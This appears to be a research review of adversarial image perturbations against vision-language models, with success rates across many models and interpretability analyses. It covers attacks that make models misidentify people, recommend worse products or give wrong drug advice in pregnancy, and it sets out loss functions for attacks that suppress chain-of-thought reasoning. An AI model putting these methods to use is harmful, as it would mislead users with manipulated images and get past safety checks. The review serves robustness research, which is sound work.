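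The researchers also took a screenshot of a news article about a drug-dealing arrest and tried to make models identify its subject as Elon Musk. When they perturbed only the photograph, the attack failed on every model. When they perturbed the whole screenshot, including the text, Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each named Musk in all five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick named neither Musk nor the real subject, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone.

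Those refusals depended on the article. A second screenshot showed a *New York Times* report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, with his name in the headline. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered when shown this one, and both said Musk every time, as did Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Llama 4 Maverick consistently gave the correct name. It was reasonable to leave the two refusing models out of the 90-pair test, but their exclusion doesn't mean that they perceived faces any more reliably than the other models.

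Even with the whole screenshot perturbed, a different question could undo the attack. When the researchers asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline correctly, looked up the full article and reported the right name. The altered image must therefore have carried information about both the original text and the attacker's target, and the question determined which the model used. A real attack falls short of the perception oracle, which removes the source completely, because a perturbation adds a misleading signal but leaves some of the true one in place. "The model answers honestly about the wrong image" describes the one-line answer about Roaccutane well, but it is a simplification for images with a lot of text.

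Longer answers can also expose the attack. The researchers perturbed a picture of Tylenol, which the medical consensus considers safe in pregnancy, so that it matched Roaccutane. Grok 4.2 warned of severe harm to the baby and then discussed Roaccutane by name. When they asked for a single sentence, Grok still gave the warning but no longer mentioned Roaccutane. In another test, Grok recommended a worn-out, unbranded pair of shoes over a new pair and praised their "Air Jordan styling", a mismatch that a buyer looking at the picture might notice.

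Comparing a manipulated image with other images may not expose a model's mistake. When shown a picture of a woman beside a copy perturbed to match a man, Claude Opus 4.6 described two people of different genders. The models that later identified the manipulated copy by its noise still didn't connect it with the original. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for a perturbed photograph of Trump, so an assistant that searched the web with an altered image could find apparent confirmation of its mistake.

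### Hand-picked targets

The shopping tests show how much a model's recommendation depends on the choice of target image. When asked to choose between a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, all the models recommended the Casio. After the researchers perturbed the picture of the $50 watch to match a Rolex, all of them recommended the $50 watch. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, picked a watch made of candy from a page of Amazon search results after the candy watch's picture was perturbed to match an Apple Watch.

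Every model preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung until the researchers perturbed the Apple Watch's picture towards a toy candy watch, and then most switched. A budget of 4/255 was enough, although the same budget had almost never turned one celebrity into another. This may be because hiding what an image shows takes a smaller change than replacing it with something specific, and the attack only had to stop the Apple Watch from looking like an expensive watch. The comparison rests on one pair of watches.

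The researchers chose the source and target images for these cases by hand. They needed a target for which an honest answer would serve the attacker, and finding one often meant testing how a model responds to different pictures. They also found some pairs easier to attack than others. The single cases therefore show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen with an arbitrary picture. The identity test comes closer to measuring a rate, since it counted all 90 pairings of its ten people.

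Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, because an attacker can try several versions privately and publish the one that works. That is fair for an attacker who can choose the picture, but someone who needs to alter a particular document while keeping its text intact has much less choice. They also found that similar perturbations can get disallowed images past content filters.

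### Tests on newer models

Later studies used stronger encoder attacks on newer models, mostly with requests to describe the image. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched groups of patch tokens as well as whole-image vectors, and varied the image's brightness and colour balance during the attack. They used 1,000 image pairs at 16/255 and counted an attack as successful if a judging model rated the descriptions of the altered and target images at least 0.5 for similarity. In August 2026, the attack succeeded in 56% to 61% of cases on three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% on Claude Opus 5 and 81% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

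On the same image pairs, the rates for slightly older models were 67% (GPT-5.4), 70% (GPT-5.5), 82% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 78% (Gemini 3.5 Flash). The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat harder to fool, but the newer Google model was not. Zhao and colleagues showed that such attacks still work on two later releases, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

These tests used twice the perturbation budget of the history and identity tests. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255, with an attack that draws on several late layers of each public encoder instead of only the last. At 8/255, the attack succeeded in 52% of cases on GPT-5.4, 40% on Claude 4.6 and 53% on Gemini 3.1. At 16/255, the rates were 77%, 82% and 81%.

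Nie and colleagues also asked six commercial models questions about altered photographs, which is closer to what users do. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the clean images to 16.1% on the altered ones. The attack therefore harms question answering as well as captioning. But the drop doesn't measure how often an attacker could choose the answer, because an answer that is wrong for the source image isn't necessarily right for the target.

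A low success rate in one test of an attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran M-Attack, the older random-crop method, on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and succeeded in 9% of 100 cases. Jia and colleagues ran a version of the same method on the same model, also at 16/255, and succeeded in 42.5% of 1,000 cases, despite using a stricter similarity threshold (0.5 rather than 0.3). The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the two groups' different sets of public encoders may explain much of it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also reached 64% on the same Claude model by concentrating the perturbation on regions that had most affected another model's answers. They did not query Claude while building that attack.

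None of these three studies repeated the questions about history, identity or medicine. A model that describes the attacker's target in a caption would probably also give advice about it. But a newer model might read the text on a box more reliably or explain more often what it thinks it is looking at, and captioning tests don't measure either of these.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company that runs Grok on X, on 3 February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. xAI had not replied by the time the study appeared in May.

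## Whether the language decoder accepts a corrupted image

A perturbation can greatly change a model's internal state and still leave its answer correct. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) calls these hidden changes "representation drift" and warns that they can lead to failures later. Arokiaraj and colleagues report an extreme case in which they tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." Their attack brought the teacher-forced loss for that caption close to zero, yet the model could still describe the photograph correctly when it wrote freely. They conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the language decoder, which accepts some corrupted images and overrides others.

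### When a low loss and a correct answer can coexist

Under teacher forcing, a model predicts each word from the earlier words of the target, but in free generation it has to continue from its own words. The same mismatch arises when language models are trained, and researchers call its harmful effects exposure bias. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questioned whether exposure bias is a serious problem, but *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors accumulate in free generation and that perplexity, a standard score based on the teacher-forced loss, does not reflect this.

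For a short target, simple arithmetic limits the mismatch. Suppose the model always writes its most probable token. It will then write any target token whose probability is above one half. A token with a probability of one half or less adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss. For a target of K tokens, this means that

average loss < (ln 2) / K ⟹ the model writes the whole target

The threshold is an average loss of 0.23 for a three-token target and 0.035 for a twenty-token target. A long target can therefore have a low average loss and still fail at one token. A three-token target with a loss near zero can fail only if something else, such as the prompt, differs between the two runs.

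In the coconut experiment, Arokiaraj and colleagues sorted the images by their loss in the encoder run, which used no text prompt, but gave the model a prompt when they asked for a caption. Their cut-off for a successful encoder run was also 0.5, well above 0.23. Either fact could produce a gap without any special resistance in the decoder. A gap is also not inevitable. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reported that LLaVA's freely written text matched an attacker's sentence exactly in 99% of tests at the same budget of 16/255.

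### Reading a layer's provisional word

To find out where the target word gets lost, Arokiaraj and colleagues used the logit lens. Each decoder layer updates a vector for every token and passes it on. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives one score (a logit) for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer:

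scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(hℓ)

The result is a rough estimate of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. A word's rank is its place in the list of scores, from highest to lowest. The model would write the word at rank 1, and the lowest rank in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is 152,064.

The method can also read image tokens, although the model is never trained to predict words at those positions. Neo, Ong and colleagues tried it on ordinary photographs in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). In LLaVA-1.5, 23.7% of the tokens that covered an object decoded to the object's name at the best layer for that image, usually about four fifths of the way through the decoder. Some tokens decoded to finer details, such as "diam" for the diamond pattern on a sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model related to the one in the coconut experiment, only 6.5%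 of tokens decoded to the right object.

### Tracking the word "coconut"

The 200 photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and each of the two PGD runs took 500 steps of size 4/255. Arokiaraj and colleagues call an image "susceptible" if the encoder run succeeded and the model then wrote "coconut" (38 images), "gap" if only the encoder run succeeded (9 images), and "resistant" if the encoder run failed (153 images).

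Image statistics barely predicted which images the encoder attack could corrupt. A measure of object texture that had worked for older image classifiers had a correlation of −0.05 with the encoder-run loss, and nine image statistics together explained about 7% of the loss's variation. The subject of the photograph seemed to matter more. Between 50% and 67% of truck and train images were susceptible, while no bird or bed images were.

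The logit lens gave these average ranks for "coconut" in the attacked images, with the change from the clean versions:

| Group | Images measured | Rank at connector | Change | Rank at last layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 38 | 8,714 | 5,724 closer | 15,224 | 3,754 closer |
| Gap | 9 | 10,258 | 2,274 closer | 17,172 | 3,232 closer |
| Resistant | 50 of 153 | 8,571 | 3,619 closer | 19,787 | 1,580 further away |

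At the connector, the attack had raised the target word's rank in every group. In the resistant images, the word had fallen below its clean rank by the last layer, and the reversal came at around layers 15 to 18 of 28. Arokiaraj and colleagues interpret this to mean that the encoder corrupts all the images by a similar amount, and the decoder then amplifies the corruption in some and suppresses it in others. They suggest that the suppression comes from the decoder's feed-forward sublayers, which hold learned associations, and that a bird or a bed creates a stronger expectation than a cluttered street.

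### Why the ranks don't settle the matter

The table fits this account badly. The susceptible images' shift towards the target shrank by about a third between the connector and the last layer, rather than being amplified. The gap images ended with almost the same shift, although the model never mentioned a coconut in response to them. The two groups' shifts differed by 3,450 ranks at the connector but only 522 at the last layer. If the ranks are meaningful, most of the difference between the groups was present before the decoder processed the images. Both comparisons are uncertain, though, because there were only nine gap images.

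The comparison between susceptible and resistant images has a more basic flaw. An image counts as resistant because the encoder attack failed on it, so the two groups already differed at the encoder. A simple classifier trained on the connector's output could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.858, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Arokiaraj and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular, because the group labels also come from the encoder's output. Even with that caveat, the comparison doesn't show that the decoder received similar inputs and treated them differently. The pattern of trucks and birds has the same problem. The target word appeared for 38 of the 47 images on which the encoder attack worked, so the pattern may mostly reflect where that attack succeeded.

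When Arokiaraj and colleagues supplied "A", the first word of the target, and checked the rank of the second word, "coconut", as the next token, it was exactly 3,488 for all 200 photographs, both clean and attacked. They call this an architectural constant of the model. It is more likely that the measurement did not depend on the image, because 200 different photographs should produce at least slightly different ranks. The code may have passed the image to the model for the first token and dropped it for the second.

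That rank is also incompatible with a loss near zero. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so it adds at least 8.16 to the total loss, and the average over three tokens can't fall below 2.7. Gains on the later tokens therefore could not have hidden the failure on this one, as Arokiaraj and colleagues say they did. The attack also failed on the first token in most cases. It made "A" less likely in every group, and "A" was the model's top choice for only about 9 of the 38 susceptible images. The rank of 3,488 should not be used as evidence until someone repeats the measurement.

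The logit lens may be unreliable in both the early and late layers of the decoder. Neo and colleagues note that connector outputs, which the first half of the table is based on, have no meaning when decoded into the vocabulary. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens for a white plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found image tokens in late layers that decoded to commas, articles and prepositions. The method can also fail on text. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of one language model, and that even where it seems to work, layers may represent the same feature in different ways. Comparing each attacked image with its clean version removes any bias that the two share, but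 it doesn't make a shift of a few thousand ranks meaningful when the word remains more than 15,000 places from the top.

### When the image contradicts expectation

The lens readings are correlational, and Arokiaraj and colleagues could not get a causal test to work on this model. The usual causal test is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs and inserts internal vectors from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position. If the answer changes, the inserted vectors carried information that the answer depended on.

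Other groups have used patching on clean images that contradict what a model expects, such as a picture of a blue banana. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about the colours of such objects. When a model wrongly answered "yellow", its internal state distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as strongly as when it answered "blue", with a ratio between the two cases of 0.81 to 1.20. Simple classifiers could also read the true colour a tenth of the way through every decoder, about equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong. A decoder can evidently receive visual information and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. This makes the coconut hypothesis plausible, though it doesn't show that decoders treat adversarial noise the same way.

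Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then inserted vectors from the run on the yellow banana into the run on the blue one. Replacing the vectors at every position changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visible colour to the expected one. Replacing only the text positions changed at most 2%, and replacing only the last position, where the model produces its answer, changed at most 1%. This shows that the image tokens still carried the colour at that depth. It is weak evidence that the decision happens at that depth, because replacing every vector makes all later layers process a different picture.

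In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) patched eleven models at a range of depths, comparing each image with a grey copy. The effect of removing the colour depended on the image tokens in early layers and on the answer position in late layers. The shift occurred between 53% and 74% of the way through the decoder. This probably explains why patching the last position had so little effect for Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who patched most of their models earlier than that. Neo and colleagues found a similar pattern by blocking attention from an object's tokens to the last position. Blocking it in the first ten layers of LLaVA-1.5 left accuracy unchanged, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its normal level.

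In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the changeover came at 73% of depth, or about layer 20. The reversal in the coconut experiment came earlier, at layers 15 to 18. If that reversal was real, it probably happened within the image tokens, before the decoder had finished moving their evidence to the place where it forms the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell also used a version of the logit lens to predict which of two candidate answers each model would choose. Its AUC on Qwen2.5-VL-7B was close to guessing, at 0.58 at 63% of depth and 0.57 at 75%, compared with at least 0.80 on the LLaVA models.

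The evidence also suggests that the feed-forward sublayers are not the main source of suppression. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five models pictures of objects in the wrong colour and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. They then disabled small sets of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the decoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this changed 68% of answers about the usual colour and 2% of answers about the visible colour. Disabling the most influential feed-forward sublayers changed 29% and 1%, respectively. The feed-forward sublayers mattered more in the 3-billion-parameter version, where disabling them changed 74% of answers about the usual colour.

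Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models follow the image by default and need extra processing to answer from memory. When asked for an object's usual colour, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it only 56% of the time if the picture showed a different one. A decoder with this default seems poorly suited to routinely overriding corrupted images. However, the wording of the two questions indicates which source to use, so some of the heads may respond to that wording rather than resolve a conflict between image and memory. When the researchers kept the question fixed and varied the image, disabling the heads they identified changed between 2% and 41% of the image-based answers, depending on the model.

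### How much protection expectations give

Vankadaru and DuTell estimated how expectations and image quality combine. They measured the strength of an expectation as the lead that the expected answer has over the other when the model gets no image, and they varied the clarity of the image with blur and noise. The fitted rule is

log-odds of the image's answer = a · log(clarity) − b · (strength of expectation) + c

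Both weights were positive in all eleven models, though b could not be distinguished from zero in one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, b was 0.14, so each extra point in the expected answer's lead lowered the odds of the image's answer by about 13%. Together, the two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases. Expectation therefore shifts answers in a consistent direction but poorly predicts the model's response to any particular image.

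In these experiments, the image was accurate and the model's expectation caused the error. The same reliance on expectation could protect a model when an attacker has corrupted the image, but it leads to mistakes on unaltered pictures of unusual things. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how knowledge of popular subjects lowers accuracy on simple counting and identification.

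Expectation is a less obvious explanation for the coconut attack than for the blue banana. A banana painted blue has no yellow left in it, but a perturbed photograph of a truck may still encode a lot of information about the truck. A correct caption may therefore come entirely from the visual evidence that survived the attack, rather than from the decoder's expectations. Patching between clean and attacked runs of the same photograph could help to separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did that.

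*On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) provides more direct evidence that language can protect an answer. Adding a short sentence of context to the prompt greatly improved the accuracy of three models at classifying attacked images. In some cases, accuracy was higher than on clean images without the sentence. According to the paper, this happened because two of the models were answering from the added sentence and ignoring the picture. This kind of protection is of little use to someone who wants to know what a picture shows.

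The choice of encoder can determine whether an attack succeeds. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tested whether attacks at 4/255 could make LLaVA write each of five strings. The attacks always succeeded with the standard CLIP encoder and never with TeCoA or FARE, two encoders trained to resist perturbations. Zini and colleagues found that attacks computed on the vision encoder alone remained highly effective across several models, which suggests that decoders do not routinely override corrupted images.

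## Pixel attacks on models that reason before answering

If a perturbation corrupts what a VLM perceives, a chain of thought might correct the error, repeat it or add new ones. The outcome depends on what the attacker optimised the perturbation to do and on whether the model still has access to accurate information while it reasons.

### Three attacks on a chain of thought

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, ran an early experiment on this question. They gave LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo multiple-choice questions about images and asked for a rationale of at least three sentences, followed by the letter of the chosen answer. They then ran PGD through the whole model for up to 200 steps at 16/255, with one of three losses:

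answer attack: L₁ = CE(letter, correct letter)

rationale attack: L₂ = KL(rationale, clean rationale) + L₁

stop-reasoning attack: L₃ = −CE(output, "The answer is") + L₁

In each attack, the attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss. CE is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the specified text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the word probabilities in the rationale have moved from those for the clean image. The answer attack only pushes the model away from the correct letter. In the rationale attack, any change to the reasoning also raises the loss. The stop-reasoning attack makes the model open with the answer template, so it skips the rationale even though the prompt asks for one.

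The researchers attacked only questions that a model had answered correctly with reasoning, so its accuracy with reasoning started at 100%. These are the accuracies after each attack on A-OKVQA, a set of commonsense questions about photographs:

| Model | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
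| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.74% | 36.22% | 21.88% | 12.02% |
| MiniGPT4 (7B) | 0.76% | 16.06% | 29.06% | 2.87% |
| OpenFlamingo | 3.52% | 11.14% | 10.79% | 4.95% |

The LLaVA results suggest that the rationale protects the answer, since accuracy was much higher with it and fell again when the attack made the model skip it. The stop-reasoning attack was the strongest of the three on every model. It did not reduce LLaVA's accuracy to 0.74%, perhaps because the prompts differed and such an attack does not always stop the reasoning (MiniGPT4 still reasoned in about 5% of cases).

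Of the other two attacks, the rationale attack did better than the answer attack on LLaVA but worse on MiniGPT4. This is probably because the rationale attack's loss rewards a harmless rewording as much as a change of fact. Wang, Han and colleagues examined 100 rationales from each model and found that successful attacks had usually changed words that the answer depended on, while failed attacks had mostly left those words unchanged.

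The rationale seldom contradicted a wrong answer. When the answer attack succeeded on LLaVA, the rationale had changed in 97.89% of cases, although the attack's loss did not include it. In one example, a model mistook a panda with black eyes for a monkey in sunglasses and gave a rationale consistent with that answer. Reasoning helped little when the task was only to identify what an image showed. On three small sets of ImageNet classes, accuracy under the answer attack was zero without reasoning and between 1% and 4% with it.

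Some of LLaVA's apparent protection may come from a weakness in the attack. To save time, the researchers used teacher forcing with a rationale that they refreshed only every ten steps, and they stopped the attack as soon as the predicted letter was wrong. The model then wrote its own rationale from the perturbed image. If that rationale led back to the correct answer, the attack counted as a failure and they did not resume it. Such a mismatch between the attack and the final test is much less likely with a model that answers directly.

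The models are also poor stand-ins for current ones. LLaVA couldn't reason in steps until the researchers fine-tuned it to do so. Without reasoning, OpenFlamingo got 34.80% of its selected questions right on clean images, so some of its correct answers may have been guesses. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train VLMs that write hundreds of tokens of reasoning and sometimes revise earlier steps. Such a model has more chances to correct a mistake, and an attacker might find it harder to suppress its reasoning.

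### When the reasoning text is wrong

An attack on the image changes both the picture and the reasoning, which makes it hard to tell how much the reasoning matters. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, altered only the text. They tested five models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, using five benchmarks mostly about where things are.

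The researchers first suppressed the reasoning by replacing it with a block of uninformative text. Across the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. The largest rise was 6.15 percentage points and the largest fall was 2.25. Without the reasoning, the models spread their probability over more possible answers but were right about as often. On questions like these, an attack that stopped the reasoning would do little harm unless it also changed the answer.

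Next, they began the chain of thought with a false statement that supported a wrong option and let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, and adding "But I think" after the false statement restored part of it. They then used a separate language model to check whether the conclusion of each chain of thought matched the final answer. Three different judges all agreed in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

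Many correct answers followed reasoning that supported a different option. The models that best withstood the false start also had the most mismatches between reasoning and answer, even when nobody had tampered with their reasoning. They appear to have kept their accuracy more by ignoring the false reasoning than by correcting it. SpaceR, one of these models, gave a particularly clear sign of this, because the probability it assigned to the correct letter under normal conditions predicted which answers would stay correct after the false start (AUC 0.945, compared with 0.637 for Vision-R1).

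This kind of robustness is unlikely to help against a pixel attack. If a model's answer hardly depends on its reasoning, a false chain of thought can do little harm, but accurate reasoning also can't correct an initial misreading of the image.

Training may make the problem worse. When Zhao, Shah and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning, accuracy rose while the match between reasoning and answer generally declined, although results varied widely between random seeds. A direct reward for this match restored it. When they combined that reward with training on misleading and helpful hints, the model tended to follow the helpful hints instead of checking them against the image.

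The commercial models o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than the open models, and their answers matched their reasoning more often. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers could write the false start directly into an open model's reasoning but could only instruct a commercial model to begin with it.

### Swapping clean and corrupted reasoning

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the image and separated the image's effect from that of the reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words, with three models built on it that reason in hidden vectors (LVR, Monet and SkiLa). A latent reasoning model computes a short series of vectors, often around ten, and feeds each one back in as input before it writes an answer. This takes much less computation than writing out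 hundreds of words.

The attack ran for up to 50 steps at 4/255. It raised the score of a chosen wrong answer at the punctuation mark that ends the question, just before the reasoning begins. It therefore targeted the answer the model favored before reasoning and relied on the reasoning to then support that answer.

On V*, a visual-search benchmark, accuracy fell from 42% to 8.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72% to 0.3% for LVR. Across three benchmarks of 100 to 150 questions each, the model that reasons in words kept 15% to 33% of its clean accuracy, while the latent models kept 0.5% to 18%. Written reasoning may have corrected some errors, but in most cases the model still answered incorrectly.

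Chen and colleagues then gave each model the attacked image with the reasoning it had produced for the clean image, and the clean image with the reasoning it had produced for the attacked one. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The other two benchmarks are MMVP and MMStar.

| Image | Reasoning written for | Qwen2.5-VL: V* | MMVP | MMStar | LVR: V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
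| Clean | Clean image | 42% | 73% | 56% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Clean | Attacked image | 25% | 31% | 24% | 72% | 70% | 58% |
| Attacked | Attacked image | 8% | 9% | 18% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Attacked | Clean image | 25% | 40% | 52% | 0% | 5% | 13% |

In the second row, Qwen2.5-VL-7B received a clean image along with reasoning generated from the attacked image, and it still scored 17 to 41 percentage points lower. The model often followed errors in the reasoning text even though the clean image contradicted them.

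In the last row, reasoning that came from the clean image restored almost all the lost accuracy on MMStar. That reasoning may well have stated the correct answer already, so the result shows that the model uses accurate text when someone supplies it, not that good reasoning can repair a corrupted perception. A model under attack has to write its own reasoning from the corrupted image, as in the third row.

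Swapping the reasoning made almost no difference in LVR. Its accuracy on clean V* images stayed at 72% when all its reasoning vectors were replaced with zeros, while Monet's fell 8 points in the same test. The vectors also barely changed with the input. In SkiLa, the vectors for a clean MMVP image and its attacked version had a cosine similarity of 0.978, and vectors for different questions were just as similar, at 0.980.

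These results therefore provide little evidence about whether reasoning in vectors is inherently more fragile than reasoning in words. The latent models behave much like models that answer at once, and their near-total failure resembles LLaVA's 0.74% without a rationale. The choice of attack may also have favoured Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since an attack on the first inclination does not directly target the words that follow. Against random noise of the same size, each latent model kept a slightly larger share of its correct answers than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on every benchmark.

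### Does more reasoning help?

If reasoning corrects some errors, longer reasoning might correct more. In early 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* by varying how long versions of the model o1 reasoned before answering. On several text tasks, such as arithmetic problems with an attacker's message inserted into the prompt, the attacker's success rate approached zero as the reasoning grew longer.

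The result for images was much weaker. The researchers asked o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, to classify the pictures in Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images that another group had perturbed at 16/255 to mislead Google's chatbot Bard. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, read the results as showing that more reasoning lowered the error rate only from 46% to 39%. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so these rates include ordinary mistakes. Longer reasoning also improved accuracy on the clean versions, so resistance to the perturbations may explain little of the 7-point drop.

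McDonald and colleagues proposed that reasoning helps only if training has prepared the model to make sense of attacked inputs. They compared the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 with two versions trained to resist perturbations. FARE-LLaVA has a vision encoder fine-tuned on attacked images, while Delta2-LLaVA's training used attacked images throughout. They also tested two much larger models without such training. Each model classified the Attack-Bard images with and without a chain of thought. The last column gives relative robustness, calculated from their figures as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

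| Model | Clean images, without → with reasoning | Attacked images, without → with reasoning | Relative robustness, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 55% → 54% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 91% → 92% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 100% → 101% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 23% → 27% |
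| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 43% → 40% |

Only the two specially trained models improved significantly on attacked images (p < 0.01). McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds robustness to models that already have some. The evidence for a difference between models is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On 200 images, LLaVA-1.5 gained 13 correct answers and FARE-LLaVA gained 19. The difference between those gains could easily be chance, even though only FARE-LLaVA's was significant.

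The last column supports a simpler explanation. Reasoning improved the models' image classification in general but left the proportion of accuracy lost to the attack almost unchanged. Delta2-LLaVA classified attacked images as well as clean ones even before it reasoned, so there was no lost accuracy for reasoning to recover. Reasoning helped it equally on both because it perceived both about equally well.

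A test with much longer reasoning supports the same conclusion. McDonald and colleagues required InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason, to use a fixed number of reasoning tokens, up to thousands per image. The extra reasoning significantly improved performance on attacked images only after they had fine-tuned the vision encoder to resist perturbations. One attacked image showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 reasoning tokens, the fine-tuned model mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer.

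However, the benefit of longer reasoning didn't grow steadily with the encoder's robustness. Some versions of the fine-tuned encoder made the model more accurate on attacked images but reduced how much it gained from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement.

In the clearest test, the reasoning model did not see the images. Each of the three LLaVA models described the attacked pictures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified them from those descriptions, with and without a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens. The ordinary LLaVA described a picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as a "colorful abstract representation of a person swimming", and Claude answered "seashore" under both settings. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank" without the reasoning budget but gave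 the correct answer with it. Across the whole set, longer reasoning did not improve Claude's results on attacked images when it relied on the ordinary LLaVA's descriptions.

Longer reasoning can also give an attacker more to exploit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that open text models become more robust with more reasoning if the reasoning stays hidden, but less robust if attackers can access the intermediate steps. They did not test images. Zaremba and colleagues found a text counterpart to the stop-reasoning attack, a prompt that made o1-mini in particular reason less and fail more often. They noted that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning, but Wang, Han and colleagues reported that a simple check of this kind raised many false alarms because easy images need no reasoning.

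### What the reasoning can consult

In the text attacks on o1, the original arithmetic problem stayed in the prompt, unchanged, alongside the attacker's message, so a model that reasoned for longer could rework it and reach the right answer. A model given a perturbed photograph usually has no unaltered copy to consult. Reasoning can still help if the perturbation leaves enough accurate visual information, which may be why a rationale helped LLaVA against an attack on the answer letter. Such an attack needs to change only what leads to the wrong letter, whereas an attack optimised on the encoder's features, like those in Attack-Bard, tends to corrupt the description that the reasoning starts from.

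A model can also look at the image again while it reasons. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, measured how often this happens and whether it matters. For each token t, they calculated aₜ, the share of attention that goes to the image, averaged over the middle layers of the decoder. They compared it with bₜ, the average share over the previous 16 tokens:

revisit signal at t = max(0, aₜ − bₜ) / bₜ

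A high value means the model is returning to the image after a stretch of reasoning in words. Correct chains of thought had recurring peaks, while in incorrect ones the peaks more often stopped after the opening. Blocking attention to the image at the peaks reduced accuracy more than blocking it at other, random points. In failed attempts, adding attention to the image where peaks would have been corrected some of the answers.

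They then trained models to give more credit to steps that lead up to such moments. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers are based on the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.6% after this training and 62.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gains persisted on altered images, but the alterations were not optimised attacks.

Looking at the image again during reasoning gives limited protection against pixel attacks because, in the usual design, the encoder processes the image only once and the model returns to the same visual tokens each time. If the perturbation has made those tokens represent a cat, looking again will mostly confirm that the image shows a cat. It can correct a reasoning mistake or recover an overlooked detail, but it cannot restore information that the tokens no longer contain.

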